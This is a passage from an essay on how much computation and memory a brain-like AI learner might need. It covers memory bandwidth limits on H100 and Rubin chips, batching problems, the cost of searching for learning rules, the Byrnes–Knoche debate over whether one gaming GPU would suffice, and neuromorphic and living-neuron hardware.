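Reading this memory quickly is harder than buying it. Nesov calculates that an H100 needs about 20 milliseconds to read its entire memory, and that Nvidia's newer Rubin chips need 13. If every hidden variable had to change every millisecond, a machine with full memory would run 13 to 20 times slower than a brain, and a 30-year childhood and education would take at least 390 years. Matching the brain's speed would require spreading the same data over 20 times as many H100s, or 1.5 million. The largest known datacentre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has computing power equal to that many H100s, according to Epoch AI. These figures describe the worst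 case, since a program would rarely need to update every variable every millisecond.

AI companies get around slow memory by handling requests in batches, but a person-like learner would make that difficult. If a thousand copies each lived a different life and changed its own synapses, their parameters would soon differ, and the chip would have to read each set separately. The copies could share one set by pooling what they learn, as AI training does with its batches of examples. But then the shared parameters would be trained on a thousand lives, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to learn from one.

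Chips already differ in ways that FLOP counts don't measure. A Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes an index from Epoch AI that estimates how many AI agents a chip can serve at once. The index covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. On this index, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, though its lead in peak operations is much smaller. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated speed.

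### Searching for the learning rule

The lifetime table gives the cost of one successful run by someone who already knows what to build. Finding the method takes many runs, most of which fail. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* points out that the usual training figures cover only a model's final run, not the experiments before it. It puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024, with $9 billion projected for 2025. Infobae's estimate for the Astra run is $500 million to $1 billion. Even a record-breaking final run may therefore be a small part of what a company spends to develop its models.

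If neurons are complicated, both this search and the final run would need more computation. With as much computation as Astra's training used, researchers could simulate a thousand 30-year lives at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and test a different learning rule in each. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s they could simulate ten. If they used a leaky memory neuron for every cell, they could simulate only half of one life. They would normally start with much smaller networks and shorter lives, but small tests can mislead, as they did with several of the brain-inspired learning rules.

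The most realistic version of Sutskever's worry may be that researchers could have enough compute to imitate neurons once, but not enough to experiment with them freely. This problem becomes less serious as computing gets cheaper, and people looking for a substitute can run their experiments on ordinary units.

### One gaming card or a thousand

Byrnes guesses that a machine with human-level intelligence would need only "something like one consumer gaming GPU" to train and to run at human speed. Knoche replies that training it would probably take at least a thousand times more computing power than the best consumer card can provide.

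A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range, and has 32 gigabytes of memory. If the brain's work takes 10¹³ FLOP/s, one card could do 30 years of it in a year and a half. At 10¹⁵, matching the brain's speed would take five cards, and at 10¹⁷ it would take 500.

Memory is a bigger problem for Byrnes. Knoche starts by assuming that a synapse is worth one parameter, which he calls probably conservative because the imitation experiments suggest that neurons may do more than artificial units. At four bits each, 150 trillion parameters take up 75 terabytes, or the memory of about 2,300 cards, which alone gives him his factor of a thousand. If synapse counts overstate the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000, as Byrnes suspects, the requirement falls to between 2 and 23 cards, which is still more than one but close enough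 for a guess of this kind.

Knoche and Byrnes also disagree about what lets a learner learn from less data. Knoche's higher figure reflects his view that it takes extra computation, though he accepts that a finished system might fit on a gaming graphics card, since a trained model can be much smaller than the one that did the learning. Byrnes replied that his low figure comes mainly from trying to work out what the brain computes, not from human sample efficiency. He thinks most of the neuron's complicated behaviour is irrelevant to that computation.

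Knoche's estimate looks safer because it fits the experiments so far, in which learning from less data usually took more computation. Byrnes's guess depends on the brain doing little arithmetic and storing little information, and on an algorithm that nobody has found. The experiments can't rule out his guess, though, because they all used known algorithms.

A reader of Knoche's post raised two more problems with the single card. Training an adult-level mind might take years or decades, and graphics chips work efficiently only when they process many examples together. The reader thought these problems hardly affect when such a machine could arrive, because datacentres able to handle a quadrillion parameters were only three to five years away.

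The disagreement makes little difference to Sutskever's question, because a leading AI company already has enough hardware whether the system needs one gaming card or a thousand. A thousand cards perform about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same as 200 H100s. Knoche gives a thousand as a minimum, but even a hundred times more would be only 20,000 H100s. Whether one card is enough does matter a great deal for who could build such a system, and Knoche concludes that governments could still regulate it by controlling access to large amounts of computing.

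### Brain-like hardware

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain, such as keeping memory next to the circuits that use it and computing only when a spike arrives. They could greatly reduce the energy needed to move data. The benefit would be largest for a single learner with its own changing synapses, because it can't share each read from memory with other learners.

Some of these chips also use analogue circuits, in which a continuously varying voltage represents a quantity. Such a circuit could be built to respond to its inputs much as a dendrite does, with its own physics producing the nonlinear behaviour that a digital chip would need billions of FLOP to calculate. If engineers did have to copy every neuron in detail, this hardware might make the case in the bottom row of the lifetime table practical. The FLOP estimate would then reflect the difficulty of simulating neurons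 on digital hardware, which is poorly suited to the task.

Designers of brain-like hardware must decide which features of a neuron to build in before anyone knows which ones help with learning. Researchers can test one learning rule after another on the same graphics chip, but a circuit made for a particular kind of dendrite is hard to change. Brain-like hardware would therefore be most useful after researchers had found the learning rule, and they would probably still search for it on ordinary chips.

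Living neurons come with all of their machinery, so nobody has to choose which parts to replicate. Cortical Labs already sells access to them, and Scientific American describes a commercial platform with an interface for developers' programs. But the culture that played Doom played it badly and had only about 200,000 neurons. A human brain has about 430,000 times as many. Living cells also learn only at their natural speed, and developers can't copy what one culture has learned into another, whereas they can copy a trained model.
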